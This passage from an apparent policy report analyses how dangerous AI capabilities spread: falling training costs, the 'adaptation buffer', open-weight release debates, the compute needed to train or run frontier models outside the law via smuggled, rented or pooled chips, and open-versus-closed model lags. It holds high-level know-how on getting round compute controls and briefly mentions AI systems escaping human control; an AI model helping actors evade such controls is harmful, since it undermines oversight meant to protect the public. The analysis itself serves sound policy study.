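The argument depends on dangerous abilities spreading. One reason to expect this is that any given ability becomes cheaper to achieve over time, a point Narayanan and Kapoor used against licensing. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) examines the consequences. The cost of training a program to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of labelling pictures, fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 by 2021.

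In their model, performance p depends on the money i that a developer spends on training compute:

p = f<sub>t</sub>(i)

The same budget buys a better model every year, which has two effects. The access effect is that any given level of performance takes a smaller budget, so more people can afford it. The performance effect is that each developer can build a better model with its budget, so those with the largest budgets reach new levels of performance first.

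Pilz and colleagues trace how an imaginary "Capability X" spreads. A company with a huge budget gets it first, then a smaller company, and eventually an individual can afford it. By then the first company has gone well past X. The same process can therefore keep the leader ahead while spreading a dangerous capability, so evidence that unlicensed developers stay behind does not settle whether they are dangerous.

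The ImageNet costs fell by a factor of about 3.76 a year. If a dangerous ability cost $100 million to train at first and became cheaper at the same rate, it would cost $1 million after:

log 100 ÷ log 3.76 ≈ 3.5 years

Language models may not follow the same curve. But Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly gain from better algorithms, and chips double in value for money every two years. Together, these give a similar rate.

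An ability can spread much faster than the basic model implies, because that model assumes people use only what they have trained themselves. When a developer publishes an AI model's weights, others can use the model without paying to train it. Open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by months, so an ability usually spreads through published weights well before falling training costs would have spread it.

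Pilz and colleagues also mention an exception to the rule that the biggest spenders reach new capabilities first. Training AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein model, took about a thousandth of the compute used for GPT-3, a language model from the same year. A specialised biological model of that size could be dangerous before any large company had encountered the danger in its own models.

### The adaptation buffer

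Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that AI policies can have two kinds of target. A frontier target is the best model at any given time, and a government can track it by watching the few sites large enough to train one. A fixed-capability target is a particular ability, such as helping a novice hack the power grid. Surveillance has to keep expanding for this second kind of target, as Narayanan and Kapoor also warned. Toner compares this to a world where a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to worry about the traces in ordinary soil.

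Toner calls the time before an ability spreads an "adaptation buffer". In the simplest case, it runs from when the ability first appears in a frontier model to when it is widely available. This is close to what the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls preparation time, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at four to seven months for hacking. Toner's buffer can start earlier, as soon as people can clearly foresee the ability.

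Developers can lengthen the buffer by keeping new models private for a while, which Toner supports. Better forecasts also lengthen it by giving earlier warning, and they don't require anyone to hold back a model. For example, AI companies have started running trials of how much their models help people with the steps of making a biological weapon. Toner thought there was already clear enough warning that models would help novices create known pathogens.

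The extra months are useful only if people use them to prepare. Toner suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure, building the skills of frontier models into widely used security software, and planning how to recover from a major attack. Against biological threats, she would stockpile protective equipment and prepare to produce vaccines quickly. She offers these ideas as a non-specialist's sketch, and many of the measures need no AI.

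Project Glasswing, Anthropic's limited release of Mythos, shows what a buffer can achieve. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that trusted defenders used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The software's owners still had to fix these flaws and get users to install the fixes. Within five months, Zhipu had published an open-weight model with strong skills of the same kind.

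Toner says adaptation may fail. If progress is very fast, several threats could arrive together. Somebody could also discover a technique that makes an already public model much better at hacking, leaving almost no time to prepare. Her argument covers misuse by people, and she is much less confident that society could adapt to AI systems that escape human control, because society has no experience of anything like them.

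### Whether to adapt or restrict

People who accept the fixed-threshold argument draw opposite conclusions from it. Toner rejects an indefinite ban on access and would put most of the effort into defences. Kapoor and colleagues also favour resilience, which they call the most neglected defence against AI risks. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) warns that export controls cannot keep up with a technology so easy to copy. It proposes defensive AI that learns what normal activity looks like and reacts to anything unusual. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) takes the milder position that adaptation complements measures that change what models can do.

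Restriction appeals more to those who doubt that defenders can move quickly enough. Papadatos says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", because ransomware crews can change their tactics within a week, too fast for hospitals to match. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, replies that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more, which Papadatos considers overstated. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach, but it is a technology company with unusually skilled staff. Kapoor and colleagues themselves expect slow organisational change to hold back AI's effects on society. This is a problem for a strategy of resilience, because hospitals and water companies also change slowly.

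David Evan Harris, a former Meta employee, argued for restricting open-weight models in *How to Regulate Unsecured “Open-Source” AI* (2023). Harris reasons that hundreds or even thousands of criminal syndicates, terrorist groups and foreign agencies are organised enough to misuse a model, but very few could train one close to the best open-weight models, because doing so might cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Publishing the weights gives the other groups a model they could not have made. Harris compares restricting these models to limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, which governments try to do even though they cannot get rid of them all.

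Harris proposed pausing new open-weight releases until removing a model's safety features took about as much effort as training a similar model. Developers who could show that nobody could repurpose their models for serious harm could still publish. He also wanted governments to register and license higher-risk models, and suggested a training cost above $100,000 as one criterion. A threshold that low would cover many developers, which is Toner's worry about fixed-capability rules. Harris, however, expected a standards body to keep adjusting it.

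The disagreement is partly about how abilities spread. Falling training costs would eventually make Harris's pause ineffective, but that could take years. Over months, publication matters more, and only a handful of developers publish models near the frontier. If all of them held back, defenders would gain meaningful time, but a single release would end the delay. Zhipu, which is based outside American jurisdiction, postponed the release of GLM-5.3's weights because of the model's hacking skills, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The delay was two weeks, which gives a hospital very little time to prepare its defenses.

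The fast spread of AI abilities is also a reason not to drop safeguards to win a race. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) points out that a lead gained that way may disappear within months, while everyone keeps the dangerous abilities.

The two sides disagree less about practical measures. Toner supports delaying open releases, and Harris wanted social networks and suppliers of biological materials to secure their systems during the pause he proposed. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel call for better safeguards, more resilience and agreed thresholds for release. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab, which publishes open-weight models, proposes widening access in stages. It argues that a model too risky to release today may become less risky as defences improve.

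It is harder to agree on when a model is safe enough to release. Thinking Machines Lab released its Inkling models after concluding that they were unlikely to add material risk beyond existing open-weight models. OpenAI applied a similar test to its open-weight gpt-oss in 2025. Özcan and colleagues object that the baseline for such a test can change as new models are released. One dangerous release makes the next look harmless by comparison, so the least careful developer could set the standard. Thinking Machines Lab accepts that the comparison is not enough by itself.

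### Whether better defences reduce the threat

The fixed-threshold argument assumes that a model skilled enough for an attack today will still be skilled enough later. But defenders get better models too. Pilz and colleagues suggest that large developers could use their models to find security flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Even if models stopped improving, those developers would have more chips and could run more copies of their models. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, adds that defenders outnumber attackers and control the software under attack, so they can check it with AI before releasing it.

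For software that people can patch, the objection mostly holds, because the maker can send the same fix to millions of machines for almost nothing, but the fix has to arrive before attackers make use of it. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) showed in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that GLM-5.3 could build a working attack, for about $1,000 of compute, from fixes that the Firefox browser's developers had published but not yet shipped. A published fix can therefore help attackers until it reaches users, and equipment that nobody updates stays vulnerable.

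It is also unclear whether hacking has a single threshold. Lambert, the advocate of open models, argued in early autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had come out as an open-weight model in April. He expected more security incidents, but as a faster increase in existing problems rather than a sudden jump in risk. After "Black October", a burst of serious vulnerability disclosures, he largely stood by this view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), but admitted to being nervous about it. He pointed out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack, which is a good reason to expect harm to rise gradually as models improve.

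Biological harm is harder to defend against than hacking because human bodies can't be patched like software. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a very capable protein model that still can't easily find a cure for a toxic agent developed with a weaker model. Even after someone discovers a treatment, people have to test, manufacture and distribute it, and a better model speeds up only some of that work. A fixed level of biological skill may therefore stay dangerous for much longer than the same level of hacking skill.

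The more promising defences act on the materials an attacker needs. For example, companies that make DNA to order can screen requests, which works even if the attacker has an excellent model. Safeguards inside an open-weight model offer less protection because users can get around them. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, found that GLM-5.2's safeguards were also weaker to begin with, blocking fewer sensitive biology questions than those of American models. AI developers and government institutes now treat AI-enabled terrorism as a credible concern, according to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*. Their concern doesn't establish how much a model's advice would help a novice who still has to do the laboratory work.

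Fraud against individuals exploits people's judgement, which nobody can patch like software. A model that can write a convincing message from a grandchild will still be able to do so when much better models exist. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* uses targeted scam emails to illustrate three kinds of response: preventing the harmful use, stopping the scam from succeeding, and repairing the damage. Better models can help banks and email providers flag suspicious payments and messages. But Pilz and colleagues warn that protecting people from manipulation may require monitoring their private communications.

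The idea of a threshold also fits fraud less well than it fits a biological attack. Saxe notes that AI tools for deceiving people have been widely available for a few years without completely changing how attackers work. Losses from fraud build up victim by victim, and a bank can refund some of them, so society has more chances to adjust than it would in an epidemic.

The rules also affect how far defenders can stay ahead. When the Commerce Department's order led Anthropic to shut off Mythos in June, defenders lost access too, while anyone with an open-weight model could keep using it. A limit on training could weaken defenders more slowly. Pilz and colleagues explain that when the leaders reach a ceiling on useful performance, falling costs let everyone else catch up. A legal ceiling that applied only to lawful developers would have much the same effect, eventually leaving defenders with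 little advantage except their larger supply of chips.

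## What it takes to train and run a frontier model outside the law

Training a frontier model occupies more than a hundred thousand chips for months, while the largest model anyone can download fits on a single eight-chip server. The argument that a compute shortage keeps unlicensed developers behind would be weaker if they could train with less compute, smuggle or rent chips, or pool small computers over the internet.

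### The size of a frontier run

xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, had the largest training run with a public estimate, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP according to Epoch AI. The leading companies rarely disclose such figures, and some of their 2026 models probably took more compute.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training them has grown about 3.5-fold a year. Better chips account for the difference, since a dollar spent on AI chips buys about 49% more performance each year. If the trends held from Grok 4 onwards, the largest training run at the end of 2026 would use almost ten times as much compute as Grok 4 and cost almost six times as much. These estimates may be too high, because Grok 4 was exceptionally large for its time.

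The companies also have far more chips than one run needs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, now has about 1.5 million. A Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of that capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

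Developers use most of this hardware for work other than final training runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies' spending on compute for research and development. Final runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's $5 billion in 2024, 12.3% of Zhipu's $216 million and 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million. The rest went on experiments, on generating training data and on models the companies never released.

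### A worked example

Denain and Wu convert the size of a run into money with a simple formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Chip speed is the maximum number of operations a chip can do per second, which for an H100 is 9.89 × 10<sup>14</sup> in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed the chip achieves in practice, which is less than one because the chip spends some time waiting for data or other chips. Multiplying by 3,600 converts operations per second into operations per hour.

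If chips run at 40% utilisation, each performs about 1.42 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations an hour. Grok 4's training run would then take about 350 million chip-hours and cost $0.7 billion at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. Finishing it in 100 days would require about 146,000 chips.

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight reasoning model from January 2025, took an estimated 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, or 125 times less. Under the same assumptions, training it would take 2.8 million chip-hours on about 1,200 chips and cost $5.6 million.

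Those inputs now look slightly optimistic. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 15% to 35% for the main phase of training on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. Rents for one-year H100 contracts have also risen, from $1.45 to $2.00 an hour in November 2025 to between $2.10 and $2.70 in April 2026, according to the price history in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. The second and fourth rows below use the middle of each range.

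| Run | Utilisation | Price per chip-hour | Chip-hours | Cost | Chips for 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 40% | $2.00 | 350 million | $0.7 billion | 146,000 |
| Grok 4 | 25% | $2.40 | 560 million | $1.3 billion | 234,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 40% | $2.00 | 2.8 million | $5.6 million | 1,200 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25% | $2.40 | 4.5 million | $11 million | 1,900 |

Epoch AI estimated separately that Grok 4 took 246 million chip-hours and cost $490 million. That would mean a utilisation of about 57%, which is high, but neither estimate is precise because xAI's public statements were often too vague. The number of chips is realistic too. For GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days.

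A developer with fewer chips can train for longer, but Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months aren't worthwhile, because chips and algorithms improve so fast that a developer who started later would do better. Over nine months, Grok 4's run would still need about 54,000 chips at 40% utilisation, and R1's would need about 430.

Electricity is another obstacle. Epoch AI's figures for Grok 4 work out to about 1.3 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networking, roughly what an average American home uses. The Grok 4 run in the first row would draw as much power as about 146,000 homes, and the R1 run as much as a large village.

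The cost of a final run also leaves out the experiments before it. If xAI divided its spending as OpenAI did in 2024, developing Grok 4 used more than $7 billion worth of compute. If DeepSeek divided its spending as MiniMax or Zhipu did, R1's $5.6 million would rise to between $25 million and $46 million. A follower can skip some experiments by learning from what others have published. Denain and Wu looked for signs of this and found that MiniMax spends a larger share on final runs than OpenAI, but Zhipu's share is close to OpenAI's. They drew no firm conclusion because they had only three companies to compare and wide margins of error.

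A criminal group could not plausibly carry out a training run like Grok 4's. It would need around a billion dollars, an industrial site it could keep running for months, and staff who know how to coordinate more than 100,000 chips. A rich gang might be able to afford a run like R1's if it could hire the engineers, and the 1,200 chips involved are far fewer than the 10,000 that satellites can usually detect.

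But the gang would have little reason to try, because it can already download models much better than R1 for free. Secret training on this scale would become attractive mainly if companies stopped publishing weights, or if a group wanted a specialised model that nobody else would make.

### Cheaper algorithms

The threefold yearly gain from better algorithms will put larger runs within reach, although Epoch AI considers anything from twofold to sixfold plausible. Together with the 49% yearly gain from better chips, it makes a fixed ability about 4.5 times cheaper each year. The time for Grok 4's level of ability to become as cheap as R1's run was is then:

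log 125 ÷ log 4.5 ≈ 3.2 years

That is late 2028, counting from Grok 4's release. The range of estimates for algorithmic progress puts the date between late 2027 and the end of 2029. If frontier training runs were still growing fivefold a year, the largest in late 2028 would use about 170 times as much compute as Grok 4's, so the group would still be far from the lead.

Costs may fall more slowly for an outsider. The price of renting an H100 chip rose by about 40% in the five months to April 2026, because demand for chips grew faster than supply. Outsiders also have to learn about better algorithms before they can use them, and companies keep some of their best methods secret. Distillation could lower the cost further, but the outsider then depends on having a stronger model to copy.

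Published or stolen weights would probably give outsiders this level of ability sooner. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP by the start of 2027, with scenarios ranging from 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030.

### Smuggled chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025. That would be about a third of China's AI compute, and roughly as much as xAI had at the time. The estimate's 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

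Epoch AI's estimate combines two methods. The first starts with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and press investigations describe as diverted or missing. Epoch AI lowered this total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling, which gave about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China's grey market by the volume each one sells, which gives about 700,000.

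Their rough agreement is somewhat reassuring, but both methods rely on guesses about hidden activity. Epoch AI's central assumption is that about a quarter of diverted chips are discovered, with a plausible range of 10% to 80%. Trade statistics provide a partial check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

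In the largest alleged scheme, US prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through a front company. Epoch AI converts this to about 141,000 H100-equivalents, almost exactly the number in the worked example. The indictment explicitly describes only $510 million worth reaching China, but its wording elsewhere suggests that at least half of the total did.

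Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has acknowledged that he believes people are smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China. He did so before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, according to Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he added that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and that he believes Nvidia never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them.

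Huang also wrote that he had not believed Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, was diverting chips. Epoch AI cites reporting that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, of which Nvidia could account for about 86,000 at the company's sites. Huang's admission is useful because Nvidia has a commercial interest in playing down the problem, but it doesn't narrow Epoch AI's range. The number of diverted chips was one of the points on which senators pressed him, as McGuire (2026) notes in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*

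A well-funded Chinese company can get around American controls by buying smuggled chips. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so the buyer can install them in an ordinary data centre and hire staff openly. But the total smuggled overstates what any one developer can do, because a training run needs its chips linked together and the press reports describe many separate buyers. One dealer said that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time.

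Smuggling helps a gang much less. In one deal that Epoch AI lists, a broker arranged the sale of 2,400 chips for $120 million, or $50,000 each. At that price, the 1,200 chips for R1's run would cost $60 million, more than ten times the rent in the worked example, although the buyer could reuse them. The 146,000 chips for Grok 4's run would cost over $7 billion. Large orders also attract attention, and the broker's was big enough to trigger an inspection by Nvidia staff.

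### Rented chips

Renting hardware is cheaper and more common than owning it. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, and MiniMax rents all its research compute. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 are commercially available to rent. The Grok 4 run in the worked example would use less than 2% of them.

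Finding 146,000 chips in one place is much harder. SemiAnalysis, which tracks the chip market, lists H100s without a long contract as sold out from February to April 2026. *The Great GPU Shortage*, also from SemiAnalysis, compares looking for a cluster to trying to buy drugs. Providers typically want a quarter of the price in advance on longer contracts. A customer asking for that many chips would be one of the largest in the world, so the provider would want to know who it was and where the money came from.

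A smaller run would be easier to overlook. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could complete about 70 GPT-4-scale runs in the 90 to 100 days that GPT-4's own training took. One such run would be a modest order for a large cloud company. Renting computing power is therefore the most plausible way for an unlicensed developer to train a model well below the frontier, but the provider can still check its customers, keep records and cut off those it distrusts.

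Foreign companies have had much less need to hide. In April 2026, Epoch AI said American export controls generally allowed Chinese companies to use data centres outside China, though a US rule on remote access has since tightened those controls.

### Training over the internet

Howard's idea of pooling gaming computers would avoid both smugglers and cloud companies. It is easy to confuse with training across several data centres, which the largest developers have already done with frontier models. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes companies that link their own data centres from communities that train models over the internet without central control. The companies' data centres are large and have known owners, so governments can regulate them much as they would a single site.

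The main difficulty for volunteers is slow connections. In the simplest method, each computer keeps a full copy of the model and works through its own share of the training data. After each small batch, all the computers exchange their changes to the weights. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) considers this method for DeepSeek-V3, the model on which R1 is based. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights), and a home connection that uploads 60 megabits a second would take about eight days to exchange each update. The training took about 235,000 updates, so the run would last about 5,000 years.

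Researchers have found several ways to reduce the traffic. With one called DiLoCo, each computer can work through up to 500 batches before it shares anything, which cuts the traffic 500-fold with only a small loss in quality. Other methods round the updates to fewer digits, send only the largest changes, or split the model so that no computer has to hold all of it. But going from one group of machines to eight wastes about a third of the compute, and on a simple extrapolation 10,000 groups would need six times as much compute as a single data centre for the same result.

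Epoch AI still concluded that frontier-scale training over the internet was probably technically feasible. The obstacle was a shortage of chips. By December 2025, the largest internet training runs had used between 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> and 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, about a thousand times less than Grok 4. Their compute had been growing about twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier models, and would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued.

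It is doubtful that volunteers could sustain that growth. The largest volunteer computing project, Folding@home, simulates proteins for medical research. At its peak, it had enough computing power for a training run of about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 100 days, similar to GPT-4's but 25 times smaller than Grok 4's. A network with as much equipment as Bitcoin's, worth about $30 billion, could manage 3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. But Bitcoin pays the people who run its machines, and an AI project would have to offer a comparable reward. Epoch AI expected training over the internet to stay behind the frontier for the rest of the decade.

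A decentralised training network doesn't have to reach the frontier to cause trouble for a regulator. The largest active one that Epoch AI found, Templar, had an effective speed of 9 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second. At that speed, a run as large as R1's would take about 50 days, or longer with losses from slow connections. Such a run would exceed MIRI's proposed limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, but a law that depends on inspecting large data centres would miss it.

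But these networks are hard to keep secret because they have to recruit strangers and give them the software. The existing ones belong to companies that operate in public. Such networks are more likely to add to the supply of open-weight models than to give criminals a private model.

### Running a finished model

Someone who has the weights avoids all of these training costs. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, was then the largest open-weight model, with 2.8 trillion parameters. Dugan (2026), in *What Kimi K3 Costs to Run*, works out how much memory it needs. Moonshot stores each parameter in 4 bits, and there are 8 bits in a byte:

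2.8 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

Working memory for one user brings the total to about 1.5 terabytes. Kimi K3 is a "mixture of experts", meaning that most of its parameters are divided into 896 groups, and the model uses only 16 groups for each token (a word or piece of a word). Each token therefore involves only about 104 billion parameters. This greatly reduces computation but saves no memory, because the next token may need different groups.

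An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so Kimi K3 would need 19 of them. The recommended minimum is eight newer chips with more memory, such as Nvidia's B300 or AMD's MI350X. Dugan, who works for DigitalOcean, a cloud company that rents out such chips, gives a price of about $38 an hour for eight MI350Xs, or $27,800 a month. A small business or a criminal group could afford that.

Modifying Kimi K3 takes more hardware than running it. Dugan notes that the 4-bit format is only for running the model, and that fine-tuning needs higher precision. At 16 bits, the weights alone take up 5.6 terabytes, which is four times as much memory as at 4 bits but still a tiny fraction of what a frontier training run uses.

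A patient user might manage with less. A hobbyist on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page for Kimi K3 proposed running the model mainly from the ordinary memory of a second-hand server, and estimated that this would cost $6,000 to $9,000 and produce three to six tokens a second, about as fast as a person reads. Nobody had built the machine, and other users called the prices impossible, with one putting the memory alone at about $50,000. The speed estimate may also be optimistic, because it assumed that each token uses about 50 billion parameters, half of Dugan's figure. But even at $50,000, many people could afford to run one slow copy.

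A slow copy can answer questions or write one program at a time. Running nonstop at four tokens a second, it would produce about 10 million tokens a month, while Dugan's example of a heavy user uses 50 million. An attacker searching thousands of programs for flaws, or talking to thousands of fraud victims, would need many agents (copies of the model working on their own) at the same time.

Agents on the same server can share one copy of the weights, so adding a second agent costs much less than running the first. But each agent needs its own memory for the text it is working on, and the chips must compute every token it produces. Dugan estimates that an eight-chip server has room for about 40 requests at Kimi K3's maximum length of a million tokens, 300 at 128,000 tokens, or 600 at 8,000.

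On those figures, a thousand agents working with the longest texts would need 25 servers, or 200 chips, at about $700,000 a month. With 128,000 tokens each, they would fit on four servers at about $110,000 a month. Ten thousand agents with the longest texts would cost about $7 million a month, more than the $5.6 million for R1's whole training run. The real cost could be higher, because these estimates assume each server holds as many agents as fit in its memory, and each agent slows down as the server fills up.

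Compute therefore limits the scale of an attack even when the weights are free. A gang could run dozens or hundreds of capable agents, and thousands if the work were profitable enough. By comparison, OpenAI used roughly half of its 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025 to run models for customers.

The limit loosens as running costs fall. Epoch AI finds that the price of reaching a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper-bound estimate that nearly 2 billion agents could soon exist worldwide if they ran on cheap models.

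## How far released weights trail the best closed models, and what the delay gives defenders

Anyone who can afford an eight-chip server can run the best published weights, so an outsider's capabilities depend largely on how good those weights are. Estimates from 2026 put them two to ten months behind the best closed models, though much of that range comes from measuring different things.

### Backward and forward gaps

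OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek published R1, which matched o1-preview's scores on several tests, 130 days (4.3 months) later, on 20 January 2025.

In January 2025, the best open model matched the level that closed models had reached 4.3 months earlier, when o1-preview came out in September 2024. "Lag" usually means this backward gap, measured from an open model back to the first closed model at its level. Defenders would most like to know the forward gap, which is how long they have after a closed model's release before anybody can download one as good. For o1-preview it was the same 4.3 months, but nobody can measure a forward gap until an open model has caught up. Averaging the recent forward gaps that have already closed would be misleading, because the longest ones are still open. Most published estimates are therefore backward gaps,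 and using one as a forecast assumes that open developers will keep up their pace.

The measured lag also depends on the date of measurement. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counted, for each major open-weight release, the days since a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score on an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models.

| Model | Weights published | Lag on that day |
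|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Ergo (Amazon) | December 2026 | 175 days |

After a release, the lag grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, although the model had not changed. The average lag over every day of the year will therefore be longer than the average on release days. The best American open-weight model in December, Ergo, was about six months behind, so a country that successfully blocked Chinese weights would have faced a lag of about six months instead of three.

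The measured lag also depends on the index. Moonshot AI first offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service, 12 days before publishing the weights. At that time, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that the model scored 55 on a different Artificial Analysis index, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. On the index that Raschka used, Fable 5.1 had already reached Kimi's level at the start of September.

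### Why eight points can mean four months

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of three months since January 2023. In May 2026, it estimated an average lag of four months for the first five months of that year. Both estimates use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. The increase is weak evidence that the gap is widening, because the first average covers almost three years and the second covers only five months.

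Epoch AI also expressed the 2026 gap as 8 ECI points, with a 90% range of 7 to 11. The earlier figure was about 7 points, but the two figures can't be compared directly because Epoch AI's scale shifted between editions (OpenAI's o3 model scored 144 in one and 147 in the other).

Eight points seems like a lot for four months. Epoch AI likens it to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The best closed score rose by about 12 points in the year to April 2026, from 147.3 for o3 to 159.4 for GPT-5.5 Pro. At that rate:

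8 points ÷ 12 points a year ≈ 0.67 years, or eight months

Even if the frontier gained 14 points a year, 8 points would take almost seven months.

A lenient test accounts for two months of the difference. ECI scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI recalculates them many times using random samples of the benchmark results. It treats an open model as having caught up with a closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of those recalculations, which means a model that is probably a little worse can pass. When Epoch AI instead required the open model to have the higher score outright, the average lag rose from four months to six.

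Most of the remaining difference exists because closed models improve in jumps, while the calculation above assumes a steady climb. On 1 May 2026, for example, Kimi K2.6 had the best open score in Epoch AI's table, at 151.6, nearly 8 points below GPT-5.5 Pro. If closed models had improved steadily, they would have reached Kimi's score in early September 2025. But the best closed score in the table stayed at about 150 from GPT-5's release in August until 18 November, when Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5. Measured by actual release dates, Kimi K2.6 was about five and a half months behind.

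The six-month figure is better for judging who leads, but defenders should plan on four months, since an attacker may have an equally good model by then.

### Public and private tests

A comparison of nine public and eight private benchmarks in spring 2026 found that open models trailed by four to six months on the public ones and eight to ten months on the private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public benchmark, or accidentally train it on the answers, but they have less opportunity to do so when the questions are private.

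The comparison used score thresholds, mostly five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model passing each threshold and the first open model doing so. This produced about 110 usable gaps. On both public and private benchmarks, the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since.

Other evidence also suggests that public benchmarks flatter open models. Epoch AI warns that its own estimates may be too low for this reason. On its test of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly, which developers are unlikely to have made a priority, open-weight models trailed by about seven months. Developers also choose which results to advertise. On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot AI published for Kimi K3, the model beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01 (2026), in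 *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

Several problems with the private figure would make it too high. Examiners who want to keep their questions from a Chinese developer often run its model through another hosting company, and a badly configured host can make the model perform worse. Closed developers also had more access to some "private" tests. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and examiners sent questions from the ARC reasoning tests to closed developers' services. If that exposure raised closed models' scores, it made the open models look further behind. For unfamiliar work, the true lag is probably longer than public benchmarks suggest, but eight to ten months may overstate it.

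Comparing models across several years is also difficult because tests become too easy. SemiAnalysis' *are open models catching up* picks four benchmarks to represent mid-2023, when Meta released Llama 2 70B, and describes them as simple multiple-choice questions. Once every leading model answers nearly all the questions on a test correctly, the scores show almost no gap, even if the models differ greatly on harder work.

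### Unreleased models and home computers

The leading companies are probably further ahead than published estimates imply, because the estimates leave out unreleased models. Raschka notes that these companies may have reached a given score earlier with a private model. But an unreleased model gives a hospital or a water company no extra time to prepare unless the developer shares it or at least warns people about what it can do.

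Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarizes an August 2025 finding by the organization's researchers that models small enough to run at home on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year or less. The newest open weights still need a server, so well-funded outsiders get an ability first and hobbyists get it several months later. By then, hardly any practical barrier to using it remains.

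### The British test of hacking skills

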